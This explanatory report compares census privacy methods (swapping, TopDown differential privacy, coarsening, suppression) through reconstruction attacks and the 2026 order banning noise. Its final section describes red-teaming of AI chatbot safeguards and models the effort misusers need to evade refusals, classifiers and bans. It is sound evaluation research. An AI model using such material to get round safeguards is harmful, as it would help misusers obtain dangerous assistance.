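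Bailie and colleagues say the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, and suggest judging the methods by the actual risk of disclosure. One way to do that is to test how well each resists a reconstruction attack, in which someone works back from the published tables to the individual records. In one set of experiments, swapping half of all households gave about as much protection as TopDown. This suggests that an ε of 15.19 with swapping's many invariants protects roughly as well as an ε of 52.83 with TopDown's few. Bailie and colleagues call this comparison crude, and a different attack might give a different equivalence.

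## Comparing privacy methods by attacking them

An evaluator who can't rank privacy methods by epsilon can attack each one in the same way and count how often the attack works. This works even for methods without a mathematical guarantee, so the evaluator can use it to compare swapping, noise, coarser tables and suppression. But the count depends on which attack the evaluator tries, what the attacker already knows, and how many guesses would have been right anyway.

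In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) attacked the published 2010 tables and then tried the same attack on several alternatives. The researchers were all Census Bureau employees or contractors at the time, so they could check their results against the confidential answers.

### Rebuilding the records

The Bureau published the 2010 statistics in 180 sets of tables. The attack uses 34 of those sets to recover each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (which in the census means Hispanic or not).

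Combining tables to describe a person is easiest when a block has only one resident. For one such block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows that the resident is White, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Anyone can combine these facts into a description that no single table contains.

For larger blocks, a computer program searches for a list of people that reproduces every published count. Two of the tables together show exactly how many males and females each block has in each of 38 age groups (single years up to 21, then mostly ranges of two to five years). These counts determine everyone's sex and age group, so the program only has to work out which race and ethnicity belong to which person.

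Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objects that a practically infinite number of lists fit the published tables and that each would assign people different identities. Abowd and colleagues tested how much the lists can differ. In 70 percent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list fits. Nationwide, at most 20.1 percent of the rebuilt records could be wrong about race or ethnicity. These results treat ages within an age group as the same, so many lists may still fit that differ only in whether a man is 31 or 33, but that difference does not hide his race. The objection therefore fails for the 97 million and has limited force for the other 212 million. Attackers can also find out which blocks have only one fitting list, because the check uses only public data.

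However, the 97 million records are exact copies of records in the swapped file, not of people's original answers. About 96 percent of the records in that file match the original answers on all five facts, with ages compared by group. In blocks with fewer than ten people, only 74 percent do.

### Adding names

The rebuilt records have no names. To add them, an attacker needs a list of people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The attacker matches each person on the list to a rebuilt record with the same block, sex and age, and learns the person's race and ethnicity from that record.

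Abowd and colleagues tried two such lists. They compiled one from data that four companies sold around 2010, and only 37 percent of its records agreed with the census on a person's block, sex and age group. They took the other from the census itself, leaving out race and ethnicity, to represent an attacker with very good outside information. They then compared each inference with the person's original answers. The attack's precision is the share of links that lead to a correct inference.

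| Outside data | People linked | Correct inferences | Precision | Precision of guessing the block's largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 166 million | 68 million | 41% | 46% |
| Extract from the census | 268 million | 209 million | 78% | 77% |

The last column shows the results when the attacker ignores the rebuilt race and ethnicity and assumes that everybody belongs to the most common group on their block. This guess does better than the attack when the attacker has the commercial data, and almost as well when the attacker has the census extract. The national totals are therefore poor evidence that the tables exposed anyone's answers.

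### How much of the success is chance

*The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (Ruggles and Van Riper, 2021) raised this problem with an earlier version of the study. The Bureau had reported that 46 percent of its rebuilt records matched a real person on the same block in age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a new random pair of age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6 percent of the time. Assigning everyone their block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct 77.8 percent of the time. Multiplying the two gives about 41 percent, so the Bureau's reconstruction did only slightly better than chance.

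In one experiment, the Bureau swapped half of all households, and the match rate fell only from 44.6 to 42.7 percent. The Bureau concluded that even extreme swapping doesn't protect people, but Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that most of the matches were coincidences. Their explanation is more plausible, because swapping half the households should make real matches much rarer.

Abowd and colleagues reply that several records in the simulation can match the same resident, while their own method uses each resident only once. That is a fair criticism of the simulation's 41 percent figure, but the national totals are still weak evidence for the Bureau, since simple guessing does about as well in Abowd and colleagues' own results. The smallest blocks are better evidence. In blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses matched on age and sex only 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's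 records matched on all four characteristics about 20 percent of the time.

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, guessed people's race and ethnicity by choosing the most common combination on their block, using 2010 data that the Census Bureau had protected with TopDown. The guesses required only an address, covered 98 percent of people, and had an average precision of 75 percent. For 11 percent of people they were almost certain to be right, because everyone on the block belonged to one group. Francis argues that correct guesses of this kind do not breach privacy, because the Bureau publishes these tables so that people can learn what neighborhoods are like. Francis therefore doesn't conclude that TopDown fails, and argues that the Bureau was wrong to treat similar success by its own attack as a breach.

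### Leaving one person out

Abowd and colleagues agree that such guesses are harmless, because an attacker could make them about someone who never answered the census. They count an inference as a breach only if the attacker could not have made it from the same tables computed without that person's record. This is called the leave-one-out baseline, and differential privacy is based on much the same comparison.

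Suppose a block has nine White residents and one Asian resident. If the Bureau removed one White resident's record, the other records would still suggest that he was White. If it removed the Asian resident's record, the tables would show nine White people, and anyone guessing her race from them would get it wrong. An attacker who guesses her race correctly must therefore have used her own answer.

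Applying this baseline exactly would mean removing each person in turn and repeating the swapping, the tables and the attack each time. That would take far too much computing, so Abowd and colleagues concentrated on people for whom the answer is clear. These people are outside their block's largest racial and ethnic group, share their combination of sex and age group with nobody else on the block, and live on a block with only one possible reconstruction. If such a person's record were missing, the attacker would have nothing to link to.

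About 3.4 million people with usable records meet these conditions. With the census extract, the researchers linked 2.4 million of them and correctly inferred race and ethnicity for 2.3 million, a precision of 95 percent. Guessing the block's largest group should never work for these people, but it was right 2.5 percent of the time, presumably because the guesses came from the swapped file, in which a block's largest group can differ from the true one. Random guesses in proportion to the block's racial and ethnic mix were right 20 percent of the time. With the commercial data, the researchers correctly inferred race and ethnicity for only 560,000 people, but the precision was still 95 percent.

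The paper's abstract describes this result as 95 percent accuracy for 3.4 million people, but the 95 percent applies only to those the attack linked. The attack failed to link nearly a million people, so it exposed about 68 percent of the group.

The 95 percent also applies only to people who differ from their neighbors, and the attacker doesn't know in advance who they are. It leaves out the cases where the attacker wrongly concludes that someone from the largest group is an exception. In the paper's detailed results for blocks with fewer than ten people, the attack was right about roughly 240,000 people outside the largest group and wrong about roughly 76,000 people within it. When it picked somebody out as different, it was therefore right at most 76 percent of the time. That is still far better than chance, since only about 7 percent of people on those blocks are outside the largest group.

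The critics are right that the national match rates are weak evidence about confidentiality, but their arguments don't explain the results for the most exposed people. Guessing that a person belongs to the largest group fails for these people, and chance matches are rare on small blocks. The 2010 tables therefore revealed some people's own answers to anyone with good enough outside information. The census law protects the 2.3 million people even though they are less than 1 percent of the population.

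It is less clear how much harm this could do. Ruggles and Van Riper consider it implausible that anyone would go to so much trouble for facts often available from voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues answer that commercial databases often lack such facts about children. They add that an attacker could extend the method to other 2010 tables to learn whether a couple is same-sex, a child is adopted, or a household has more people than its lease allows, though they didn't test those extensions.

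### The same attack on other methods

Abowd and colleagues applied two versions of swapping and the 2020 settings of TopDown to the original 2010 answers, then repeated the attack. The table shows the results for attackers with the census extract. The last two columns cover the 3.4 million most exposed people.

| Method | Records rebuilt correctly, all people | Precision, most exposed | Share of most exposed inferred correctly |
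|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2010 method | 92% | 95% | 68% |
| Swapping 5% of households | 91% | 97% | 92% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 63% | 78% | 47% |
| TopDown | 37% | 22% | 4% |
| Suppression, 1980 rules | Not attacked | Not attacked | Not attacked |

TopDown did far better than the rest, and its 22 percent is close to the 20 percent for random guessing. Across all people, the number of correct inferences from the Bureau's attack fell from 209 million on the 2010 tables to 82 million on TopDown data. Francis had expected the attack to work about as well on both.

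The 5 percent version of swapping protected the most exposed people less well than the actual 2010 method, although the Bureau reportedly swapped only 2 to 4 percent of households in 2010. This is probably because the 2010 method targeted unusual households, while the experiment gave every household the same chance of being swapped. The 50 percent version differed from the 5 percent version in more than its rate, because it could also exchange households whose sizes differed by one or two people and deliberately moved many of them farther away. The researchers ran more than 40 swapping experiments but discuss only the ones with the lowest and highest rates. These two don't show whether swapping half of all households while targeting the unusual ones would have come closer to TopDown.

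The study has no attack results for suppression because the researchers rejected it before attacking it. The 1980 rules would have withheld one of the main redistricting tables for 88 percent of blocks, making the table useless for drawing districts. Those rules also didn't prevent readers from recovering withheld numbers by subtraction. If a table shows nine residents, eight of them White, and leaves the number of Asian residents blank, a reader may be able to work out the missing number. To prevent this, the agency has to withhold a second number. The study shows that the 1980 rules were impractical, but not how well suppression protects people.

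The study also didn't test the coarser tables that the Commerce Department now prefers. It does show that coarse categories alone aren't enough, because the attack worked even though the block tables already grouped most adult ages. Coarser geography may protect people much better, but an evaluator would need to attack all the new tables together. In the 2010 study, adding two tables about race to the other 32 increased the number of people on blocks with a single solution from 83 million to 97 million.

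The comparison may have favored TopDown because the researchers designed the attack for the 2010 tables. The attack links people by sex and age, and TopDown adds noise to those counts, so many of the links are wrong. An attacker who allowed for the noise might do better. But the attack on swapping was also fairly simple, since the researchers didn't try to work out which households had been swapped. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that TopDown may be vulnerable to undiscovered attacks.

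### Floors and ceilings

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the risk, which a better attack may raise but can't reduce. Differential privacy gives an upper bound, because no attack can exceed the limit that epsilon sets.

Auditors can express the floor as an epsilon too. Suppose an auditor builds an attack that guesses whether a person's record is in a dataset. It correctly picks out 10 percent of the people who are in the data, which is its true-positive rate. It wrongly picks out 0.1 percent of the people who are not, which is its false-positive rate. Under pure differential privacy, any result is at most e^ε times as likely with a person's record as without it. This includes the results that lead the attack to pick someone out, so 10 percent can be at most e^ε times 0.1 percent. Rearranging this gives

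ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate) = ln(0.10 / 0.001) = ln 100 ≈ 4.6

If a company claims an epsilon of 1 for this algorithm, there must be a mistake in its proof or its software. A claim of 10 could be true, but the attack doesn't confirm it. If the guarantee includes a delta, the auditor subtracts it from the true-positive rate before dividing.

The false-positive rate matters as much as the successes. An attack that picks out everybody finds 100 percent of the people in the data, but its floor is ln(1/1), or zero. The Bureau's national match rates were similarly hard to interpret because they didn't show how often the same guesses would succeed by chance. The auditor also needs enough trials. If the 0.1 percent comes from one mistake in 1,000 trials, the true rate could easily be 0.5 percent, which would lower the floor to ln 20, or 3.0.

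An evaluator can rank two methods with certainty if one's floor is above the other's ceiling. For example, a method with a floor of 4.6 is worse than one with a ceiling of 2, if both numbers use the same privacy unit and the same kind of guarantee. Usually the ranges overlap. The two main TopDown files have a ceiling of 52.83, and the attack on them did little better than guessing, so the true risk could be almost anywhere below that ceiling. The census study gives no floor in units of epsilon, which would require tables made with and without particular people's records.

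An attack on a method with invariants may exceed the ceiling without disproving it, because epsilon doesn't cover what the invariants reveal. An evaluator auditing swapping's epsilon would have to compare datasets with the same invariants. The evaluator should let the attacker use the invariants as well when measuring how much swapping protects people.

### An exchange rate for invariants

Bailie and colleagues suggest using attack resistance to work out how much lower epsilon must be to offset extra invariants.

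An evaluator could raise the swap rate until the same attack does no better against swapping than against TopDown, and then compare the two epsilons. If that happens when half of all households are swapped, swapping would need an epsilon about 38 lower than TopDown's (15.19 versus 52.83) to make up for its extra invariants.

Abowd and colleagues' results show that such a rate would be crude, because it depends heavily on which people the evaluator considers. The precision figures below are for attackers who have the census extract.

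| People attacked | Swapping 50% | TopDown |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a usable record | 68% | 62% |
| Those outside their block's largest group | 33% | 20% |
| The 3.4 million most exposed | 78% | 22% |

The two methods look similar only in the first row, and even there the attacker makes 140 million correct inferences against swapping and 82 million against TopDown. For the most exposed people, neither swap rate protects nearly as well as TopDown, so the results don't show what swap rate would give equivalent protection.

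The epsilon of 15.19 also belongs to a different version of swapping from the one the researchers attacked. The formula assumes that swapped households match exactly on size, which keeps the population of every block exact. In the 50 percent experiment, the researchers relaxed that match so that block populations would not stay exact, making swapping more comparable to TopDown. The exchange rate therefore combines the epsilon of a method that publishes exact block populations with the attack results of one that doesn't.

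## Comparing privacy methods when the statistics must also be useful

Even if an evaluator found a swap rate that protected people exactly as well as TopDown, the two methods would leave different errors in the published tables. The statistics also have to be accurate enough for uses such as drawing electoral districts and studying health, and an evaluator cannot infer that accuracy from equal protection.

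### Similar errors in opposite directions

Outsiders can't see how much swapping changed the 2010 tables, because the program and the original answers are secret. Ballesteros, Dwork and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of Swapping on the US Decennial Census*, therefore wrote their own version, using Bureau publications, court documents and informal interviews with employees. Like the Bureau's program, theirs targets unusual households, and it moves them to a different tract. They ran it at swap rates of 2 and 10 percent, which they consider the limits of the realistic range. They used artificial household records for five states, which add up to the published 2010 figures for every block. For comparison, they ran ToyDown, a simplified TopDown, with enough noise to make block counts by race vary about as much as TopDown's.

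Which method looked more accurate depended on the measure. In Alabama's counties, swapping generally changed the counts of racial groups by more people than ToyDown did, but its largest errors were in the largest groups, where they matter least. As a share of each group's size, the errors were smaller than ToyDown's at a 2 percent swap rate and about the same at 10 percent. In individual blocks, swapping at realistic rates produced less random variation than TopDown, and in some states no swap rate seemed to produce as much.

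Earlier critics of TopDown found large errors in rural areas. Ballesteros and colleagues found that, for small racial groups in rural areas, even 2 percent swapping produced errors at least as large relative to group size. But swapping leaves total populations exact, so a rural planner who needs only the total has a reason to prefer it.

The direction of the errors can matter in court. Ballots are secret, so experts in Voting Rights Act cases estimate how racial groups voted. One method, ecological regression, plots each precinct's share of Black residents against a candidate's share of its votes, fits a straight line, and extends the line to an imaginary precinct where everyone is Black.

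Swapping makes that line steeper because it makes neighborhoods look more mixed than they are. Ballesteros and colleagues measured this with racial entropy, which is higher when a tract is more mixed. The average for Alabama's tracts rose from 0.598 to 0.603 with 2 percent swapping and to 0.624 with 10 percent, and it also rose in the other four states. The researchers had expected entropy to fall, since the program moves racially unusual households away. But the program also targets households for their size or their exact combination of races. White people are 69 percent of Alabama's population and still made up 39 percent of the people targeted at the 10 percent rate.

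More swapping pulls each precinct's published racial shares toward the middle while its votes stay the same, so the line relating vote share to racial share gets steeper and the groups look more divided. Random noise scatters the racial shares, which flattens the line. Suppose a state has equal numbers of precincts that are 10, 50 and 90 percent Black, everyone else is White, and the Democrat gets 18, 50 and 82 percent of the vote, respectively. Swapping changes the published Black shares to 14, 50 and 86 percent, while noise changes each share by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

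| Data used | Estimated Black support | Estimated White support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| After swapping | 94% | 6% | 89 points |
| After noise | 87% | 13% | 73 points |

Swapping and adding noise both misstate each group's support by about three or four points. But the errors from swapping would help a lawyer arguing that voting is racially polarized, while the errors from noise would help the opposing lawyer.

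Ballesteros and colleagues found both effects in data from Alabama's 2018 election for lieutenant governor. They used far more noise than in their other tests to make its effect visible, so the results show the direction of each error but not which is larger. Giving populous precincts more weight nearly eliminated the effect of noise but not the effect of swapping, so a correction that works for one method may fail for the other. Someone who compared 2010 with 2020 without any correction might conclude that polarization had fallen when only the privacy method had changed.

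These results come from a reconstruction of a secret program, and the artificial records are based on tables to which the Bureau had already applied swapping. A second version of the program, with more randomness, led to largely the same conclusions. The direction of the results is therefore more believable than their exact size.

### How two coarse tables can expose one person

Coarsening and suppression don't require adding random errors. An agency can coarsen its data by replacing a person's county with their state, or a date of birth with an age range. It can suppress data by withholding every count below five, an example from Desfontaines. The remaining figures are correct, or within a known range if the agency rounds them, but there are fewer of them and they describe larger groups.

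The loss is greatest for small groups. If every published count must cover at least ten people, a group that makes up 1 percent of the population can typically be counted only in areas with about 1,000 residents or more, which is far more than live on a typical block.

Publishing statistics only for large areas doesn't guarantee privacy, because a reader can subtract one table from another, which is called differencing. For example, if a school district covers a whole county except for one farm, where an 80-year-old widow lives alone, and the agency publishes the same statistics for both areas, a reader can subtract the district's figures from the county's to get hers.

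| People aged 65 and over | County | School district | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,314 | 2,313 | 1 |
| Below the poverty line | 415 | 414 | 1 |
| With a disability | 688 | 688 | 0 |

Every count covers hundreds of people, so both tables would meet almost any minimum count size. But together they show that the widow is poor and has no disability.

Rounding to the nearest ten helps, but not reliably. Both totals become 2,310, while the poverty counts become 420 and 410, so anyone who knows that the two areas differ by only one person can still tell that she is poor. This happens when the smaller count ends in a four, or about one time in ten. If the tables listed 20 such facts about her, the chance that they would reveal at least one is about 88 percent.

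Rounding to the nearest ten changes a count by 2.5 on average. Noise with the same average error has an epsilon of 0.4, so an attacker who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular resident is poor can't become more than 60 percent sure from the county's poverty count. With rounding, the same attacker drops to 47 percent nine times in ten and becomes certain one time in ten. Each additional table published with noise reveals more, but a single noisy count never makes the attacker certain.

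Withholding the school district's table would work only if nobody could rebuild it from others, such as tables for towns or legislative districts.

### What the 2026 order requires

The Department of Commerce order that banned noise (DAO 216-26, issued on June 4, 2026) covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish, with narrow exceptions. Its definition of coarsening includes rounding, grouping and ranges. It allows suppression only where the law prohibits coarsening, or where coarsening "would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability" of a product.

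The order makes accurate and objective information "a primary objective", to be balanced with confidentiality, but it sets no acceptable level of risk and leaves other laws in force. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that officials confirmed at a statisticians' conference in August that the Bureau still considers it unacceptable for anyone to reconstruct and identify a person's answers. The Bureau can obey both the order and the confidentiality law because it can always publish less. If a coarse table is unsafe, the Bureau has to remove more detail.

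Coarsening and noise sometimes overlap. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a nonprofit in Washington, reports that the Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding if an internal committee approves it for the product, though not for the 2030 census. This method might give 413 a 70 percent chance of being rounded down to 410 and a 30 percent chance of being rounded up to 420, which is arithmetically the same as randomly adding −3 or 7. Noise also remains, for now, in a set of local employment statistics because about a dozen states require it in their data-supply agreements.

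### The dispute over accuracy

The Census Bureau says the order responds to concerns that noise made its statistics less accurate and trustworthy. Its acting director, George Cook, said at the conference that the Bureau should "disseminate more or less what it's collected". The order's supporters have a reasonable complaint about local figures, since TopDown deliberately changes the number of adults and children on a block. Officials also argue that readers can see the effects of coarsening and allow for them. A reader who sees "410, rounded to the nearest ten" knows the true count is between 405 and 414. With noise, a reader can estimate the typical error from the published algorithm but can't put firm limits on a particular count.

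Opponents answer that the Bureau can't offer accurate local counts as the alternative. According to Brookings, many experts expect agencies to withhold more figures and publish less local detail instead. *An American privacy emergency*, signed by Dwork and other computer scientists, traces the permitted techniques to the early 1970s and credits later methods with letting the Bureau publish more detailed data. Desfontaines adds that the Bureau chose differential privacy for 2020 because it kept the statistics more useful than the other options that resisted the reconstruction attack. The Association of Public Data Users points out in its *DAO Explainer* (2026) that modern computing and AI make it easier to rebuild and identify people's records.

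Some of the criticism concerns how the department acted. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) reports that the department put the order into effect immediately and without public comment. NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) quotes an unnamed Bureau employee who predicted "the end of a lot of our data production" if the policy stays. The Bureau's leaders said in August that they were not discontinuing any product. Michael Hawes, who chaired the conference session, nevertheless said that the change would unavoidably have consequences.

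Hawes also called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision", and Hart argues that the Bureau's choice of epsilon was always a policy choice that staff presented as a technical one. They are right that somebody accountable should decide how much risk is acceptable. But whether a particular set of coarse tables stays within that limit is a technical question. The Data Foundation considers the order a legitimate kind of policy choice but also warns that a policy's goals can exceed what its methods can achieve.

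### What has happened to the statistics

In April 2026, *Noise Infusion at BEA* (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2026) described BEA's plan to replace suppression with noise, starting that summer with statistics on new foreign investment in the United States. BEA would multiply the values that companies reported by random factors. After the order, BEA adopted grouping and rounding instead, and says this lets it publish more data. It is presumably comparing the new method with suppression. The new method might be better or worse than the noise BEA had planned to use.

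The American Community Survey, a yearly survey of households, is the only source of local estimates for most of its more than 40 topics, which include income, health insurance and commuting. On August 4, 2026, the Census Bureau said it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. A month later, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, urged the Commerce Secretary to resolve the delay.

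The Bureau published the estimates on October 29, more than six weeks later than in recent years. *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), from the Connecticut data group CTData, checked some of the tables with small counts and found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or missing data compared with the previous four years. Desfontaines predicted that new releases would be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". Given CTData's findings, the prediction about usefulness looks too strong, at least for large areas.

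However, it is only weak evidence about coarsening. The one-year estimates cover areas with at least 65,000 residents, or 20,000 for a few tables, where individuals are hardest to identify. The Bureau is also changing the survey's methods gradually and doesn't expect to finish until 2029. Until then, it may make new tables from internal files that already contain noise, so the banned methods may still provide some of the protection in the October tables.

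The five-year estimates, which combine several years of answers to cover much smaller places, will be a harder test. On December 4 the Census Bureau said it was working toward releasing them in January 2027.

### Evidence that coarser tables are good enough

Hart says it is an open question how the Bureau will assess the risk from coarsening and suppression, now that it can't use epsilon for this. The obvious way is to use the 2020 answers to make all the coarse tables it plans to publish, attack them, and compare the results for the most exposed people with the results under TopDown.

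The attack would have to be designed for the new tables. If the Bureau stopped publishing race by block, an attack that links people to blocks would fail, but someone might still learn a lot by subtracting tables for overlapping areas. The test should therefore include every pair of areas that differ by only a few people. It should also include tables from the Bureau's other products.

Since a failed attack does not put an upper limit on the risk, the Bureau could also calculate which answers are possible for each person, given everything it plans to publish. If the tables always left at least two possible answers, no attacker could be certain from the tables alone. The 2010 tables fail this test for everyone on a block with only one possible reconstruction. Passing the test would not be enough, because one of the possible answers might be 99 percent likely.

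To measure the loss of detail, the Bureau could coarsen the tables until the best attack did no better against them than against TopDown, and then see which tasks people could still do. The loss could be severe, as it would have been under the 1980 suppression rules. The tasks should include some that need counts for unusual areas. Suppose a planner wants the population of a flood zone made up of 100 blocks with 50 people each. If every block count has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the error in the total has a standard deviation of 50, or 1 percent of the 5,000 residents. The planner couldn't get the flood zone's population from an exact county total, though that total would be better for someone who needs only the county's population.

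The Bureau plans to release a demonstration product for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for public comments. It will show users how much detail they would lose. But users can't judge the protection unless the Bureau also publishes the results of its attacks, because only the Bureau can check an attacker's guesses against the confidential answers.

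## Measuring AI safeguards by the effort needed to evade them

AI developers can't give their safeguards a number like epsilon, because nobody can prove a limit on what a determined person will get out of a chatbot. They can attack their own protections, as the Census Bureau's researchers did. But if expert attackers eventually get past all the safeguards, the time they needed is more useful for comparing them than a pass or fail result. Evasion effort, the time or resources a person must spend to get past a safeguard, can in principle be used to compare a refusal, an identity check and an account ban in the same unit.

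Together with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Clymer and colleagues worked out how to measure this effort. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers can base release decisions on tests of their safeguards only if they know what to measure and what threshold to set. It presents measuring the effort needed for evasion as one of the ways to do this.

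The method follows the five steps in AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. A developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then lists the safeguards, including those that keep people off the system, limit what users can get from it, or keep the other safeguards working. Next, it gathers evidence, partly from outsiders. It then plans how to reassess the safeguards after release, and finally decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI accepts many kinds of evidence, from attacks by experts to automated tests, so two developers could follow all five steps and still produce results that can't be compared. Clymer and colleagues add a common unit, the effort needed to evade the safeguards.

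### From attacks to a curve

In the example, the developer trains its assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers, separate programs that block harmful requests and answers. It also checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays people who report weaknesses, and updates its models daily to fix those weaknesses.

To test the safeguards, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to serious harm. A red team, paid to attack the system, then tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). For each member of the red team, the developer plots requests fulfilled against time spent, then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

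A curve showing attack success against the number of requests is more informative than the usual measure, the share of attacks that succeed. If a classifier stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a person who makes 100 of them has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends plotting the curve for this reason. It also recommends reporting compliance, harm and cost separately, because a single score can hide what each contributes.

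The red team has to try hard, because lazy testers would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for the risk they demonstrate, dropping those who do much worse than their peers, and making sure none owns shares in the developer. Testers can work through the requests in any order and use any resource available to a real misuser. The developer must not train its safeguards on their attacks, except through the patching that real attacks would also trigger. Otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping the testers but not real misusers.

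The scoring rules affect the result too. A misuser who acts on a wrong answer loses time, so penalizing testers for wrong answers would be realistic. Clymer and colleagues instead let testers submit as often as every five minutes without a penalty, which makes the safeguards look weaker. A developer that applied the penalty would report that identical safeguards take more effort to evade, so two estimates of effort are comparable only if the tests used the same rules.

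Most of the method's choices err in this cautious direction. That is sensible when checking one system against a threshold, but it can distort a comparison between safeguards. Professional testers are probably much faster than novices at getting past a classifier, but they may be no faster at getting a new account past an identity check. Testing both safeguards with professionals would then understate the effect on novices more for the classifier than for the identity check.

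Another weakness is that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm, as Clymer and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest testing requests that should be especially easy to get answered, since someone who can't get answers to those probably can't get answers to the rest.

### Converting bans and patches into time

During the main test, the system notifies testers when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. It doesn't ban them, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. A separate team measures the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result to account for illegal methods the team can't use.

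Suppose a tester gets 20 requests answered in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts to bans. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, the evasion effort is 30 + 4 × 15, or 90 hours. The developer could raise this to 150 hours either with identity checks that double the time needed to replace an account, or with a classifier that triples the time needed to get the requests answered, from 30 hours to 90, without causing more bans.

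Patching is harder to reproduce in a test. A real misuser who finds a weakness may get only a few useful answers before the next daily update closes it, while a tester could use the same weakness to complete the whole set of requests in one sitting. The developer therefore updates the system during the test every 24 hours or whenever a tester has fulfilled as many requests as a real misuser could use in a day (three in the example), whichever comes first. If testers rarely find weaknesses, the developer can give variations of one weakness to several testers to get more data on how well patching works.

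Evaluations don't usually account for bans in this way. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, they mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and don't address access controls or monitoring after release.

### The uplift model

A cost of 90 hours could be prohibitive or trivial, depending on how much time misusers have and how much time the assistant saves them. Clymer and colleagues therefore convert evasion cost into expected harm. They write the yearly risk in a scenario A as

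R(A) = a · D · ∫ p_A(t) f_T(t) dt

In this formula, a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from each success, and T is the time a misuser is willing to invest (not the risk threshold). The function f_T(t) describes how common each amount of time is, and p_A(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t. The integral averages this chance over all misusers.

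Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R(A_post) − R(A_none)

The paper's equation for R(A_none) contains a misprint. It uses p_pre, the chance of success with an unguarded assistant, where, by the paper's definitions, it should use p_none, the chance without any assistant. Anyone who copied the equation would calculate a negative uplift for every safeguard that slowed misusers down.

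The red team's results enter through a third equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

In this equation, r is the number of requests a misuser has had answered, Q is the number a misuser makes per day with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get r answers. At three requests a day, 60 requests take 20 days with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards adds 15 days, the misuser needs 35 days to reach the same chance of success. E(r) varies from person to person, so the developer works with a distribution.

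Experts on the threat estimate a, D, f_T and p_none, and use tests of the assistant's capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q. Experiments on people can help with these estimates. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts using leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for one laboratory task, compared with people using only the internet. However, writing a protocol is only one step in an attempt, so the result doesn't provide p_pre or p_none directly. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should run such experiments routinely, because evaluations now emphasize benchmarks and red teams over what people can do with the model.

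### Which assumptions decide the ranking

The model depends on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. Conservative assumptions may still favor one kind of safeguard over another, as the right-hand column shows.

| Assumption | What happens to a comparison if it is false |
|---|---|
| Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | The model misses harm from any quick route that a safeguard leaves open |
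| The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly | It undervalues safeguards that deter people from trying |
| Attempts are independent | It overvalues safeguards that one person can defeat on behalf of others |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It undervalues safeguards that lead to arrests or make attacks less damaging |
| Misusers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | It overvalues safeguards that people can avoid by asking for something else |
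| Misusers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | It overvalues safeguards that stop working once someone has got through |

The two-week minimum will seldom change how safeguards rank, but the other assumptions can. Errors in a and D cancel out if each has the same value for every safeguard, as in the comparison with a borderline model. The ranking depends much more on f_T, the amount of time misusers have.

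### A toy comparison

Suppose misusers make ten attempts a year. For each week of work, a misuser's chance of success rises by 0.3 percentage points with an unguarded assistant and by 0.05 points without one. Sixty percent of misusers have 4 weeks to spend, 30 percent have 12, and 10 percent have 26.

One developer uses a safeguard that takes 8 weeks to defeat and then adds no further delay, so E(r) is always 8 weeks. Another uses a safeguard that doubles the time needed for everything, so E(r) equals r/Q. Misusers can always work without the assistant if that gives them a better chance.

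| Time available | Share of misusers | Chance of success, no assistant | One-off cost of 8 weeks | All time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 26 weeks | 10% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.043 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Uplift | | | 0.059 | 0.086 |

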